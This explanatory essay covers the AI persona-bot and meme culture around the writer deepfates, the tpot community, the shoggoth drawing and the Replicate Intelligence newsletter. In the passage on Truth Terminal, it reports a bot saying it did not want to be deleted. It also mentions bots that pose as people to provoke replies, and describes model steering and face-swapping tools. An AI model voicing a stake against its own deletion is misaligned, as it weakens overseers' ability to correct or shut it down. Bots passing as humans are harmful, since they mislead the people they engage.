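# deepfates on tpot, AI memes and the online culture around language models

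## Who deepfates is, what tpot is, and how a joke about AI spreads

deepfates is the pseudonym of a writer and AI engineer in San Francisco who makes jokes, bots and events about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from large amounts of text how to continue text. (The pseudonym differs by one letter from "deepfakes", the word for forged video and audio, which is another subject.) deepfates belongs to tpot, short for "this part of Twitter", a loose network of accounts that share jokes, reading and events, and they comment on it from inside. Outside that network people have met their work mostly through a 2024 newsletter for the company Replicate and a post that helped make "slop" the common word for AI content nobody asked for.

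On their profile at GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, deepfates (2024) says they are an AI engineer, writer and concept artist, and claims that their bots, memes and events have reached hundreds of millions of people. They don't say how they counted, and the figure is probably best read as the kind of boast people make in online profiles. They say they used to work at Replicate, which hosts AI models that customers run over the internet, and now work at Upward Spiral, where they research alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people want.

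The second affiliation, with Upward Spiral, seems correct, though the date is slightly uncertain. *Member of Technical Staff*, an unsigned page on a portfolio site that is evidently deepfates' own, lists the job as "2025 - Current". A companion page, *Hacker in Residence*, mentions the sale of Replicate to Cloudflare in November 2025, so deepfates was still editing the site after that sale and left the job listed as current. This is good evidence that deepfates held the job at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence for a year later.

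In deepfates' view, much alignment research is about control. They would rather study what happens as people and AI systems change together. In one experiment, they swapped the user and assistant labels in a set of ChatGPT conversations and fine-tuned a small open model on them (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples). The resulting model sends the first message and makes demands of the human. They worked at Replicate from 2023 to 2025 and say their job was "to keep Replicate weird". They ran eight events there and released more than forty models, including video generators in the style of *Twin Peaks* and *Dune*.

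deepfates (2026) describes an earlier life in *Attention is All You Need*, an essay for the Long Now Foundation named after the 2017 paper behind today's language models. deepfates moved to an abandoned hippie commune and rebuilt its library from thousands of books heaped in the attic. For decades, the minutes of the commune's meetings read "Goats. Dogs. Dishes. Town run." deepfates left, sold books by day while working on AI at night, and then moved to San Francisco.

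The same essay opens with what they call the first funeral for an artificial intelligence, in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, had just retired a model named Claude 3 Sonnet, and deepfates invited people online to a "necromantic resurrection ritual" in a warehouse. Humans and AI voices took turns giving eulogies, which the model, still run by another company, received in real time. A mannequin was to speak for the model under a spotlight after a candlelit chant, but the power failed during the chant. deepfates began to hum to the restless crowd from the stage, and the crowd hummed along until the lights came back and the mannequin gave its thanks. On the portfolio, deepfates puts the attendance at over 200 and writes that "collective belief" raised the model from the dead, though the other company's servers are a more ordinary explanation. They call the event "a bit of a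 prank" and a few lines later ask, apparently in earnest, whether the guests were crying over a computer program. This mixture is common in tpot, where people call it shitposting, meaning deliberately absurd or low-effort joking, often with a serious point left unstated.

### This part of Twitter

Tpot is hard to define because it has no founder or membership list. Know Your Meme, a reference site for internet culture, describes it as a decentralized community, mostly on Twitter (now X), of people who follow one another and post about ideas, technology and science, along with plenty of jokes. The name is short for "this part of Twitter", meaning whichever part the speaker is in.

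It grew out of a disagreement among friends. In the late 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking. His readers formed the rationalist community around them, with a website, LessWrong, and an organisation that taught courses, the Center for Applied Rationality. *A Short History of Postrationality*, a talk by one of the people who broke away, traces the break to a conversation at a house party in Berkeley around 2014 or 2015, which turned into a book club. Its members had watched friends take the rationality courses and get no better at reaching their own goals, and they concluded that living by an idea was much harder than reasoning it out on paper. They read *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a sports manual that draws heavily on Zen, and *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's book on improvised theatre, for its chapter on masks and trance. They also read the psychologist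 Robert Kegan on how adults develop, and David Chapman's online book *Meaningness*.

The usual rationalist reply is that Yudkowsky described rationality as the art of winning, so anything that works is already rationality and "postrationality" is just another name for it. The speaker accepts the definition but thinks it doesn't fit what rationalists do, because they still behave as if enough thinking could produce a complete map of the world. He also believes he introduced the word "postrationalist" to the group, and he regretted it almost immediately because it gave an excuse to people who had never learned the reasoning they claimed to have gone beyond.

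The book club read *Ribbonfarm*, a blog by Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry, and through it met a wider set of people who had reached similar ideas from other directions. Their conversation moved to Twitter. Rao says tpot emerged towards the end of a period he dates to roughly 2014–18, and calls it only "partly a descendant" of postrationalist Twitter, while Know Your Meme says the community grew up around the time of the coronavirus pandemic. Both could be right if a small circle formed first and grew during lockdown. Know Your Meme also lists Rao among tpot's prominent people, but he writes that he consciously stayed on the margins of these communities, and there is no membership list to settle the question.

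The network also meets in person. Its best-known gathering, Vibecamp, grew out of the pandemic year 2021, when people called the group either "ingroup" or TPOT, according to the Substack writer mattiasinspace. At the camp, mattiasinspace found grappling classes, a craft table, vaguely neo-pagan rituals late at night and organised discussions of whether AI might wipe out humanity. In June 2023, after someone complained online about awkward behaviour at Vibecamp, a user named Vivid Void replied that "no one knows what the hell we're doing here" and that anyone who felt at home belonged. The reply got 327 likes and is fairly typical of the group's tone, though it doesn't help define the group.

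Tpot people also make lists of what a newcomer should read. *tpot lore & canon* (christineist, 2024), one of the longer ones, opens with a warning that it is "not representative of the entire scene" and an invitation to add to it or make another. It links to eighteen lists, maps and diagrams by other people. The document is dated October 2024, but two of its links lead to posts from July 2025, so it was edited later.

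The main part has about eighty entries, in rough order of what christineist calls "canon-potential". Entries near the top include advice on replying well to strangers, the slogan "You can just do things" and a post about a medium dose of acid. Dating documents, Sisyphus and a saga about how often one member showers are further down. Very few entries concern AI. One is Roko's Basilisk, an old LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Another is Emmett Shear's brief turn as head of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2023. "Harry potter balenciaga" refers to a parody video that its creator made with AI tools. "Welcome to the deepfates program", the in-joke around deepfates' persona, is eighteenth. A separate section of general topics adds "X risk", the danger of human extinction from AI or other causes.

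Counting titles is a crude measure, since several people on the list write about AI or work on it, but the imbalance is large enough to matter. Judging by christineist's selection, the scene was about how to live and how to post, with meditation, therapy methods and romance far more prominent than software. The list also includes *Impro*, *Meaningness* and *Ribbonfarm*, all of which the Berkeley book club was reading roughly a decade earlier.

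### A monster with a smiley face

A famous joke about language models, a drawing of a monster in a mask, is missing from christineist's list. It spread on Twitter and LessWrong, in circles that overlapped with tpot. deepfates did not create it, but it is useful here because people recorded its spread almost week by week, which is rare for this kind of joke.

The joke depends on how language models are trained. After its first stage of training, a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as though the page were an exam. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is one way to turn such a model into a polite assistant. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A second program learns from those choices to predict how a person would rate a new answer.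 The company then has the language model write many answers, scores them with the second program, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. OpenAI used RLHF on ChatGPT. The method changes how the model behaves without revealing what happens inside it.

On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, the Twitter user @lovetheusers wrote that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3 and had therefore modified it to be understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a picture. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024) describes it as showing two shoggoths side by side. Shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, are huge masses of black slime that keep growing new eyes. The first is labelled "GPT-3". The second, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", is the same creature with a small smiley-face mask.

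By early March 2023, when Know Your Meme opened its entry on the joke, the drawing had 621 likes. That is a modest success, and the first variants did worse:

| Date | Who posted | What changed | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | @TetraspaceWest | the first drawing | 621 |
| 14 January 2023 | janus (@repligate) | the masked monster recites that it only follows its programming | 216 |
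| 26 January 2023 | Alvaro de Menard | Hobbes's Leviathan replaces the shoggoth | 81 |
| 5 February 2023 | @anthrupad | labels for the stages of training | over 400 |
| 22 February 2023 | Elon Musk | a chatbot's stock phrases about being helpful and objective | 72,000, then deleted |

For seven weeks the joke spread among people who already knew what RLHF stood for. Then Elon Musk posted a version to his enormous following, and it got more than a hundred times as many likes as the original. @anthrupad's earlier picture is nearly a diagram of how a model is trained: the monster's body is the first training on raw text, a human face on it is fine-tuning on example answers, and a smiley the artist marked "cherry on top" is RLHF. People can get Musk's version without knowing any of this, as long as they have had a bland reply from a chatbot.

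People disagree about what the joke asserts. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, wrote about it in the *New York Times* on 30 May 2023 and asked @TetraspaceWest what it meant. The artist replied that the shoggoth stands for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand", and that the comparison did not have to imply that the model was evil or sentient. O'Toole, who quotes that exchange, reads the picture more darkly, as a creature indifferent to human needs whose mask lets it pretend to care. A commenter called jimrandomh went further under the Know Your Meme entry, insisting that the meme was an entirely unironic account of what these systems are, made by people who think humanity is not on track to survive them. The artist's claim is the weakest of these and the easiest to defend, because it concerns only the limits of human understanding. The others attribute an attitude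 to the machine, which nothing in the training procedure supports by itself.

Farrell and Shalizi (2023) make a different complaint, that the monster is not new. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an article for *The Economist* of 21 June, they argue that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. They attribute the meme's success to an influential community of Silicon Valley rationalists who fear that an inhuman intelligence will soon displace us. A market price condenses the decisions of millions of people, none of whom understands the whole, and it can close a factory without anyone wishing the workers harm. A bureaucracy reduces a person's life to entries on a form. People have lived with these vast, impersonal systems for centuries and have learned, unevenly, to restrain them.

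This comparison weakens the case for horror more than it weakens the drawing. The artist could accept it, since a market also "thinks" in ways its members cannot follow. But it makes the singularity seem like the wrong frame, and regulation or habit seem more relevant than dread. The comparison fits the mask least well, because no market speaks to its customers in the first person and offers to help, as a chatbot does. The older monsters were already familiar in these circles. De Menard's Leviathan is the emblem of the state, and christineist's list includes *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott's book on how governments simplify the people they rule.

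Much of the evidence for this culture consists of copies. Musk deleted his post, and other lines survive only because somebody quoted them. People also change their handles, so an old quotation may carry a name its author no longer uses. The main source on deepfates' life is deepfates, whose portfolio is on the same website as *Deep Fates program ₅*, a spoof secret dossier about themself.

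## The "deepfates program" and life among bots

On christineist's list, the entry "welcome to the deepfates program" links to something deepfates posted on Twitter on April Fools' Day, 1 April 2023. The list gives no date, but Twitter builds each post's ID number from the time of posting. Without its last 22 binary digits, the ID is a count of milliseconds from a moment in November 2010, which puts this post at 17:19 UTC, mid-morning in San Francisco. christineist doesn't explain the joke, so only the post's nickname, date and place in the canon are certain.

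The joke lasted at least a year and a half, because the same greeting closes *Deep Fates program ₅*, a fictional leaked dossier that mentions events from late 2024. The dossier closely resembles the stories of the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write up imaginary monsters as numbered case reports. In this story, the Long Now Foundation, a real organisation devoted to long-term thinking, has an invented "Memetic Resilience Division" and is worried about DF-001, a scheme to change what people believe by releasing AI-written stories among them. The scheme's agents are "personality clones", language models trained to imitate particular people. In the story, "deepfates" may be one person or a name shared by several, with alternate selves at work in parallel timelines.

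The file has no byline. Deepfates presumably chose to publish it, since it is on the same site as their portfolio, but a friend or a language model could have written it. The writer mixed real names with invented events. Microsoft's Bing chatbot really called itself Sydney and alarmed its users in February 2023, though the dossier moves this to April, the month of the original post. Vibecamp is also real, but the story that three people there dreamed of talking to themselves in "adjacent timelines" is invented. An addendum lists deepfates' websites, including a "chatbot avatar" at deeperfates.com.

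deepfates had published something similar on 9 September 2021, under the heading "Just a story, don't worry about it". It poses as an extract from a novel of 2016 in which GPT-3, then still four years from release, turns to address the reader and plants a "narrative virus" in their mind. Both texts rest on the idea that reading about the thing is enough to catch it, which is also roughly how an in-joke recruits people.

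### How to make a persona bot

The personality clones are the least fictional part of the dossier, because somebody had already made one of deepfates two years before the April post. They used huggingtweets, a tool by the engineer Boris Dayma that turns any Twitter account into a bot. A time stamp in the address of the bot's picture suggests a date of 29 March 2021. The tool downloaded 3,246 of deepfates' tweets, removed 230 retweets and 647 very short tweets, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the remaining 2,369. deepfates may have made the bot, but any fan could have done so too, since Weights & Biases' *Hugging Tweets*, a guide to the method, promised a working model of anyone's tweets in five minutes.

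Bots of that generation picked up a person's style more easily than their meaning, as the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman concluded after fine-tuning GPT-2 on several people's tweets. He put five outputs from each bot to a vote and made pictures of the winners, so the funniest results partly reflected human taste.

By November 2024 much better models were available, and deepfates gave away a script for preparing the training data, *Convert your twitter archive into a training dataset and markdown files* (deepfates, 2024). It works on the archive that Twitter lets people download, which contains their own posts and the text of posts they have liked. For each reply the archive's owner wrote, the script looks in the archive for the post it answers and joins the two. It then removes @names and hashtags and labels the text in the format that companies use to train chatbots. In that format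 the "user" normally asks for help and the "assistant" gives it, but here other people's posts become the user's lines and the owner's become the assistant's. Every example begins with an instruction to the model, which by default is "You have been uploaded to the internet".

The labels matter because a model trained on such a file learns to produce the assistant's lines. In the role-swapping experiment, deepfates relied on this to make a model talk like a chatbot's user, and has published the reversed conversations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The largest version has about 511,000 entries.

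The choice of material also shapes the clone. Twitter's archive leaves out posts that the owner answered but did not like, so the script has to drop the replies to those posts, and presumably many of the owner's quarrels go too. The record of a like doesn't show what the liked post was replying to, so a "conversation" is one remark by somebody else, followed by the owner's answer and any additions to it. Threads in which the owner replies only to themself go in as one long speech. Stand-alone posts go into separate files for people to read and never reach the training data, so the clone misses the one-line jokes that may have made the account worth cloning.

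The training file also contains the words of people who never agreed to be in it. In the month deepfates published the script, a developer at Hugging Face released a collection of a million Bluesky posts and then apologised for the lack of consent. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan thinks the developer meant well and points out that the dataset's description prohibited using it to build bots. Angry users put many of the company's staff on blocklists anyway. Someone who objected to the Bluesky collection might still object to the script, though it uses other people's posts mainly as cues for the owner's replies and runs on the owner's computer.

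The next step is fine-tuning. A training program gives the model the beginning of an example, compares its prediction for the next word with the word the owner wrote, and adjusts the model slightly to make the owner's word more likely. It repeats this across the whole file. Modal's *DoppelBot*, a kit for imitating one's boss from messages in the office chat program Slack, uses a form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model is mostly large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves such a table, W, unchanged, trains two much narrower tables, B and A, and adds their product, so that the model works with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, which brings the job within a hobbyist's budget.

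Finally, the maker connects the model to an account. *Bluesky Claude Bot (Python)* (madebydanny.uk) is a small program that does this. It watches for posts that mention the bot, sends them to a model and publishes the answers, splitting long ones into several posts. It records the posts it has processed so that it doesn't answer twice. This bot uses Anthropic's Claude with written instructions and no fine-tuning, which is quicker but usually gives a looser imitation of a real person.

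### A duck in the hellthread

A persona bot doesn't have to imitate anyone real. In the last week of April 2023, less than a month after the "program" post, Bluesky, an invitation-only social network much like Twitter, began to let in large groups of Twitter's jokers. *Not entertaining. Not engrossing. But fun*, an issue of the newsletter Garbage Day from the following days, describes how the newcomers used a bug. When a reply thread grew too long, it stopped loading properly but kept sending notifications, which nobody who had replied could mute. A reporter accidentally started the first of these "hellthreads", and others then used them for role-play and for photographs of their own backsides. Bluesky's staff told users that a fix would have to wait until the responsible programmer came in on Monday.

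One prominent participant, according to Know Your Meme's *Hellthread / Hellrope (Bluesky)*, was Berduck, an account that posted as a duck, in baby talk. It used AI to answer people's posts with questions, which drew more replies and sent everyone more notifications. The entry is a submission that the site's editors were still checking. Garbage Day confirms the bug and the general mood, but it doesn't confirm Berduck's part.

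deepfates' role in this is less clear. Know Your Meme doesn't name Berduck's maker. deepfates has published a model called berduck-qwen2-1.5b, last updated on 7 August 2025, so they had some connection with the character. But that model cannot have run the account during the hellthread, because it builds on Qwen2, which the Chinese company Alibaba didn't release until June 2024. deepfates may have created Berduck and later rebuilt it on a newer model, or they may have made a tribute to somebody else's bot.

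People's tolerance for a bot depends a good deal on whether they can tell it's a bot. In December 2024, Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* described accounts that replied to strangers to say they respectfully disagreed, apparently to provoke an argument. One user he quotes suspected that somebody was testing software to rent out. Berduck behaved in nearly the same way, replying to people to get more replies, but its duck persona made it obvious that it wasn't a person. The polite accounts could be mistaken for people, and answering them took real effort.

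### Puppets and their audience

By early 2026 Bluesky had more elaborate bots. In *The marionette theater of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood calls them "stateful" agents, meaning that they take notes on the people they meet and use those notes later, so they seem to remember. He compares them to a witch's familiars because each one depends on a human patron who pays for the computer, sets its policies and connects it to an account. Underwood first tried to write the essay as "Against Familiars" but found that he could not.

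The warmest reaction he quotes is from Daniel Lowd, who wrote on 6 February 2026 that Bluesky felt "a little like living on Sesame Street", with humans and puppets getting along and learning together (123 likes). Eugene Vinitsky found it "fairly distasteful" that bots pretended to be human and to have feelings, and added, "Vaguely parasitic." His two posts got 81 and 23 likes. Lowd and Vinitsky may disagree less than it seems. As Underwood remarks, people can enjoy Big Bird without believing that he has an inner life, and Vinitsky objected to bots that pretend to have one.

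Underwood would rather treat the matter as theatre than as ethics, partly because people find it easier to live with differences of taste. He borrows an argument from an essay on marionettes by the early nineteenth-century German writer Heinrich von Kleist, in which a dancer claims that puppets move more gracefully than people because they are not self-conscious. A bot can likewise stay entirely in its role, whereas a person's account sooner or later reveals a bad mood or a dull hobby. Underwood's example of success is Void, an agent that poses as a social scientist studying the network and talks rather like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. When Vinitsky jokingly asked for a bot that would argue in the most infuriating way possible, someone replied that Void already did, and Void answered that its communication was "optimized for high-density information transfer".

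On this view a bot spoils the act when it posts at length about its journey towards consciousness, much as an actor would by apologising to the audience for having a bad day. Underwood leaves open whether bots could have inner lives, which makes his position easier to share but less helpful when users turn abusive. *is the detachment in the room agents cruelty and empathy* quotes an account of what happened to Penny, another agent Underwood discusses. A user told it to kill itself, and others joined in with death threats and insults such as "clanker", a slur for robots. Penny had no way to block anyone, so it wrote the code for a block function and messaged its creator for approval. That it needed its creator's permission supports the comparison with familiars.

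In 2026 deepfates was also posting on Bluesky. Their view was closer to Lowd's, and they described AI as mostly "cool" and empowering. Many Bluesky users would disagree. When Bluesky introduced its own AI, Attie, the responses included "Cool! How do we block it?", and Tangermann, in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, judged that most of the user base seemed hostile. The hostility was vocal, but people who reply to an announcement are not a fair sample of everyone who reads it.

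### What LLM whisperers do all day

deepfates also put a question to people on their own side. They asked "LLM whisperers" and "AI naturalists" what they actually do all day. LLM stands for large language model, and a whisperer is someone who studies models by talking to them at length instead of running formal experiments. "Naturalist" suggests much the same activity, with the model as wildlife. The question could be teasing, but it is a useful one because it asks for a method. Whisperers already offer plenty of findings, and it is hard to know what to make of them without knowing what the person did to get them.

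Truth Terminal, a bot that posted on X, shows why. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, its maker, Andy Ayrey, told Zarinah Agnew that early on the model produced statements that it did not want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. These statements may not reveal what language models want, because Ayrey had fine-tuned the model on conversations between himself and a modified version of Claude, material he calls a "corruption" of his own chats. The statements could have come from his side of those conversations, from Claude's, or from the many stories about frightened robots in the original training data. Ayrey warns that people who talk to these systems often don't realise they are "speaking to a mirror of sorts".

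Selection makes a transcript harder to judge. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. If one answer in a hundred is eerie, somebody who tries 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. In a longer conversation, a person who picks the best of five replies at each of ten turns ends up with one of almost ten million possible paths. The transcript is genuine, but it reflects the person's taste as well as the model's tendencies. To judge it, a reader would need to know the exact model, its instructions, the number of attempts and the replies the person discarded.

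Whisperers can reasonably defend their method by calling themselves "naturalists". Field biologists also notice behaviour that nobody would have thought to test in a laboratory, and some model behaviour may appear only after hours of conversation. But field biologists also record the days when nothing happened, and where a second observer should look. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild*, a dataset deepfates has liked on Hugging Face, instead covers many conversations, cataloguing values that Claude expressed in ordinary use. It can show how common a behaviour is, but not much about how one long conversation develops.

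The selection had financial consequences in Truth Terminal's case. The bot often posted about how ideas spread, and in October 2024 cryptocurrency traders responded by creating a token called Goatseus Maximus, named after an old internet shock image. Its price rose until the tokens allocated to the bot were worth over a million dollars, and some people called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. The mock dossier turns this into an operation by the deepfates program, with trades that happen nanoseconds before their causes. Ayrey told Agnew that the bot offered branching continuations and he chose which to follow. He was unsure whether the "agent" was the bot itself, the model whose humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf, or the ideas that had moved people to make and promote the coins.

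## A newsletter for people who play with models

In 2024, while people who followed Truth Terminal read conversations that Andy Ayrey had steered, deepfates was writing for people who could run models themselves. Replicate gave deepfates its mailing list that May, and as the company's "hacker-in-residence" they started *Replicate Intelligence*, a bulletin that is probably their longest commentary on this culture. They called it weekly and nearly kept to that schedule, publishing the ninth issue ten weeks after the first.

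In *Replicate Intelligence #1*, deepfates (2024) plans the newsletter around "my theory" that the reader is trying to do cool things with AI and has heard enough about closed platforms. A closed platform lets customers use its model but keeps the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, private, while anyone can download the weights of an open model. deepfates thought that people busy building things were missing "the DIY hacker stuff", so the first issue includes a voice-cloning model that businesses may use, a notebook that works through the arithmetic of Meta's Llama 3 one operation at a time, smart glasses that cost $20 to build, and a method from Toyota's research institute for converting a model to a design that is cheaper to run.

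The early issues evidently went to people already on Replicate's mailing list, few of whom can have asked for the newsletter. A week after the first issue, in *Replicate Intelligence #2*, deepfates (2024) promised "a way to sign up to this newsletter. Like, on purpose!" deepfates also claimed to have made every change that readers requested, and denied, unconvincingly, that a broken reply address had kept requests from arriving.

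### Talking to a bridge

The happiest item in the first issue was nevertheless about a closed model. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper on the inner workings of Claude 3 Sonnet, which deepfates would hold a funeral for the following year. deepfates called the title "ironically unreadable" and explained the method in a short paragraph.

As a language model works through a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list rarely means anything a person could name. Anthropic trained a smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of reusable parts. If x is the list, the network looks for

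x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is constant, each d is a direction that the network learns once and keeps, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. The training penalises the network for rebuilding x badly and also for using many parts at once, so each list gets a short description. The researchers then look for the texts that make a particular f large. For one of these "features", the texts were about the Golden Gate Bridge.

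That alone doesn't show that Claude uses the feature, so the researchers held its strength at ten times the highest value they had seen while the model wrote. When asked about its physical form, the altered Claude answered that it was the bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. deepfates wrote that Claude "literally thinks it is itself the bridge", which goes further than the experiment does. Changing the feature changed what Claude wrote, which is good evidence that the feature matters to its output but doesn't settle whether Claude thinks anything. A tenfold setting is also far outside normal use, so it is a poor guide to what the feature ordinarily does.

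For deepfates, "the best part" was public access: "THEY LET US TALK TO GOLDEN GATE CLAUDE!" Anthropic had opened the altered model to the public on 23 May, the day before the issue came out, and left it up for about a day. deepfates doesn't explain the excitement, but one likely reason is that most people had previously seen only examples picked by someone else, and now they could ask their own questions, including dull ones. This partly solves the problem with whisperers' transcripts, since people who have the conversation themselves know how many tries it took, though they could do this only while Anthropic allowed it.

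deepfates therefore pointed readers to repeng, a free library for doing something similar to open models with "control vectors". They added that Anthropic's paper didn't mention this earlier line of work, which had caused "some stir" on Twitter and LessWrong. Willison, in *Representation Engineering*, summarises an explanation of the technique by the programmer Theia Vogel. The user writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", runs them through the model and collects the lists of numbers inside it. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the main direction v in which the two groups differ. While the model writes, the user adds a multiple of v to its internal numbers, turning h into h + αv, and a larger α gives a stronger effect. With control vectors the user decides in advance which quality to look for, whereas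 Anthropic's network came up with its own features and people labelled them afterwards. The do-it-yourself version is much cheaper, but it is less likely to turn up a feature that nobody thought to look for.

Other people were soon making their own versions of the joke. cuuupid's *garden-state-llama* is a version of Llama 3 trained "to hyperfocus on New Jersey" using another technique, ReFT. According to *Replicate Intelligence #3*, a summary on Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, the third issue included the model and an anecdote about a language model that took itself for a gerbil.

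By then deepfates could use Golden Gate Claude to explain other research. In *Replicate intelligence #4*, deepfates told readers that OpenAI's search for concepts in its own models used a similar technique, and linked to code for steering GPT-2. At the end of July Google released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. In *Replicate Intelligence #9*, deepfates (2024) introduced it by asking, "Remember Golden Gate Claude and Garden State Llama?" This is the newsletter's clearest case of a joke used to convey technical news, because readers who remembered Golden Gate Claude already had a rough idea of what Google's tool was for.

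The joke makes the method look tidier than it is. Someone who has seen only the bridge feature might expect every feature to have an obvious name. Neuronpedia, a public website where people can browse such features and steer models with them, lists one from Llama 3 labeled "references to New Jersey politics and political figures". That label is narrower than "New Jersey", and it is a guess that GPT-4o-mini, another language model, generated from examples.

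### A command line for imagined worlds

WorldSim, the toy in the second issue, requires no access to a model's internal workings. Nous Research, a group that makes open models, had just put it back online. WorldSim looks like the text window where programmers type commands. Normally a command starts a program and the window shows the result. In WorldSim, a language model writes what the window might plausibly show, so a user can type a command for a program that nobody has written, such as one that lists the villages of a kingdom, and get a list.

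Each command and answer is added to one growing text, which the model continues. There is no separate map of the kingdom, so a village stays where it was mainly because the earlier answer is still in the text. If the session grows longer than the model can take in, the model may put the village somewhere else. A person who plays with WorldSim for an hour will probably notice that the helpful chatbot is only one of the parts a model can play, which is also roughly the point of the shoggoth drawing.

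deepfates described WorldSim in one sentence and left the praise to Matt Muir, who writes the newsletter Web Curios. Muir said that most AI creativity left him "very cold" but that the scale of the imagining here was "really quite spectacular", and he went off to inflict plagues on his medieval peasants.

deepfates had a stake in it too. In March 2024 they had organised the event at Replicate's San Francisco office where Karan Malhotra of Nous first showed WorldSim in public. He used CLooI, a tool by janus, who had posted one of the early shoggoth variants. A podcaster known as swyx filmed the demonstration, and deepfates puts the views at more than 800,000 in *Hacker in Residence*. The podcast Latent Space agrees that it went "completely viral", though swyx is one of its hosts and so not a neutral witness.

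Latent Space gave the name "Summer of Simulative AI" to the craze that followed. Two years later, its *Simulation* describes the craze as a brief summer that has since returned as "very serious business". Simile AI, a company that simulates people, runs tens of millions of simulations for clients such as the pharmacy chain CVS. The introduction to an interview with Simile's chief executive puts their accuracy at 85 to 99 per cent against human focus groups, which are themselves an uncertain guide to what customers will do.

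Social scientists have also combined simulation with the kind of steering used for the bridge. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) had a model play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to share money with another who has no say. Ma found directions inside the model for changes such as "male" to "female" and altered them while it played, with substantial effects.

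### Hot Mark Zuckerberg

In August the newsletter moved from virtual worlds to digital likenesses of people. Plushcap's *Replicate Intelligence #11* describes an issue on AI-made worlds for virtual reality, with one tool that turns crude drawings into playable game scenes and another for live video chats with "digital twins". In the twelfth issue, deepfates described becoming "Hot Mark Zuckerberg" in a deepfake experiment.

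The name almost certainly refers to a doctored picture of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The picture went viral on X, and The Daily Beast (2024) reported with some dismay that people were "thirsting after" him. Yalcinkaya (2024), in *On Mark Zuckerberg and the tech bro glow-up*, dates it to April and mentions the beard. deepfates probably put on Zuckerberg's face with Deep-Live-Cam, since the same issue features it. Ecosyste.ms' *Deep-Live-Cam* describes the program as a "real time face swap" that works from a single image. Software of this kind finds the face in each webcam frame and draws another over it, keeping the user's expression and the angle of the head. Nearly 40,000 people had bookmarked the program on GitHub by November 2024.

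According to Plushcap's *Replicate Intelligence #12*, the experiment led deepfates to reflect on identity and reality in a world full of digital simulations, and to end by playfully questioning whether they existed. In the ninth issue, a few weeks earlier, deepfates had argued something related in their own words. They wrote that a model that generates a picture does the same thing as a model that recognises one, because both apply patterns learned from data. They first called the model "a mirror of the world", then corrected this to "a simulation of us", because the mirror consists of the language and videos that people chose to share. They expected people to use it to see themselves and one another, and later models to train on the results, which would change what counts as common sense.

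Comparing a language model to a mirror is a useful correction for anyone who thinks WorldSim shows them another world. The comparison fits Golden Gate Claude less well, because Anthropic altered the model to change what it said. Companies do this less visibly whenever they train a model to be polite.

deepfates never says outright that people learn what a model is by playing with it. They come closest in the tenth issue, on a feature that lets an image generator start from the user's own picture instead of random noise. deepfates, in *Replicate intelligence #10*, warned that it has trouble turning a colour photograph into black-and-white line art, asked readers to imagine "how far the pixels would have to wiggle", and told them, "Experiment and let us know what you find!" But the bridge, the command line and the borrowed face all fit the idea. In each case the player does something silly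 and finds out something true, for instance that a live face on a video call proves very little.

That last lesson has become more useful, though scammers can learn from the same tools. In January, University at Buffalo (2026) published a forecast that software will soon synthesise whole participants in video calls, and that scammers will use avatars that respond to their victims.

A joke can also overstate a finding. The twelfth issue mentioned a preprint suggesting that dreams serve as synthetic data, artificial examples on which a system trains itself. At about the same time, Rao (2024) came across a tweet that said "the brain finetunes on synthetic data while it sleeps" and linked to what was probably the same paper, *The brain simulates actions and their consequences during REM sleep*. The tweet led him to think about storytelling as a way for whole societies to dream and learn together.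 The line is memorable and got at least one person to read the paper, but it conflates simulating an action in a dream with learning from it.

### Influencers with better jargon

The journalist Max Read attacked this style of commentary in *The A.I. business influencer guys must be stopped* (2023), a year before the newsletter began. Most of the article is about people who post threads on earning $3,000 a month with ChatGPT, but he includes "a whole community of weirdos" who peddle "large language model mysticism". He writes that they pose as cool shitposters but are "unmistakably A.I. Influencers with a better grasp ...". He says they call themselves "postrats" or "TCOT". "TCOT" is presumably a slip for tpot, since it was an old hashtag for conservatives on Twitter. He doesn't name deepfates.

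Read's deeper complaint is that the influencers are confident about a technology nobody understands well, and he thinks anyone whose view is "Not Sure" gets little reward on Twitter. The newsletter does fairly well here, because most items link to a paper, code or a working demonstration that readers can check. In *Replicate intelligence #6*, written in a week with little news, deepfates put a question mark after a claim about how Google had trained its new models, said that a leaderboard passed "my sniff test so far", and asked readers to write in with anything the issue had missed. When a small Google model beat every version of GPT-3.5 in a popular ranking, deepfates said the ranking might be wrong, because the model did worse on a standard exam.

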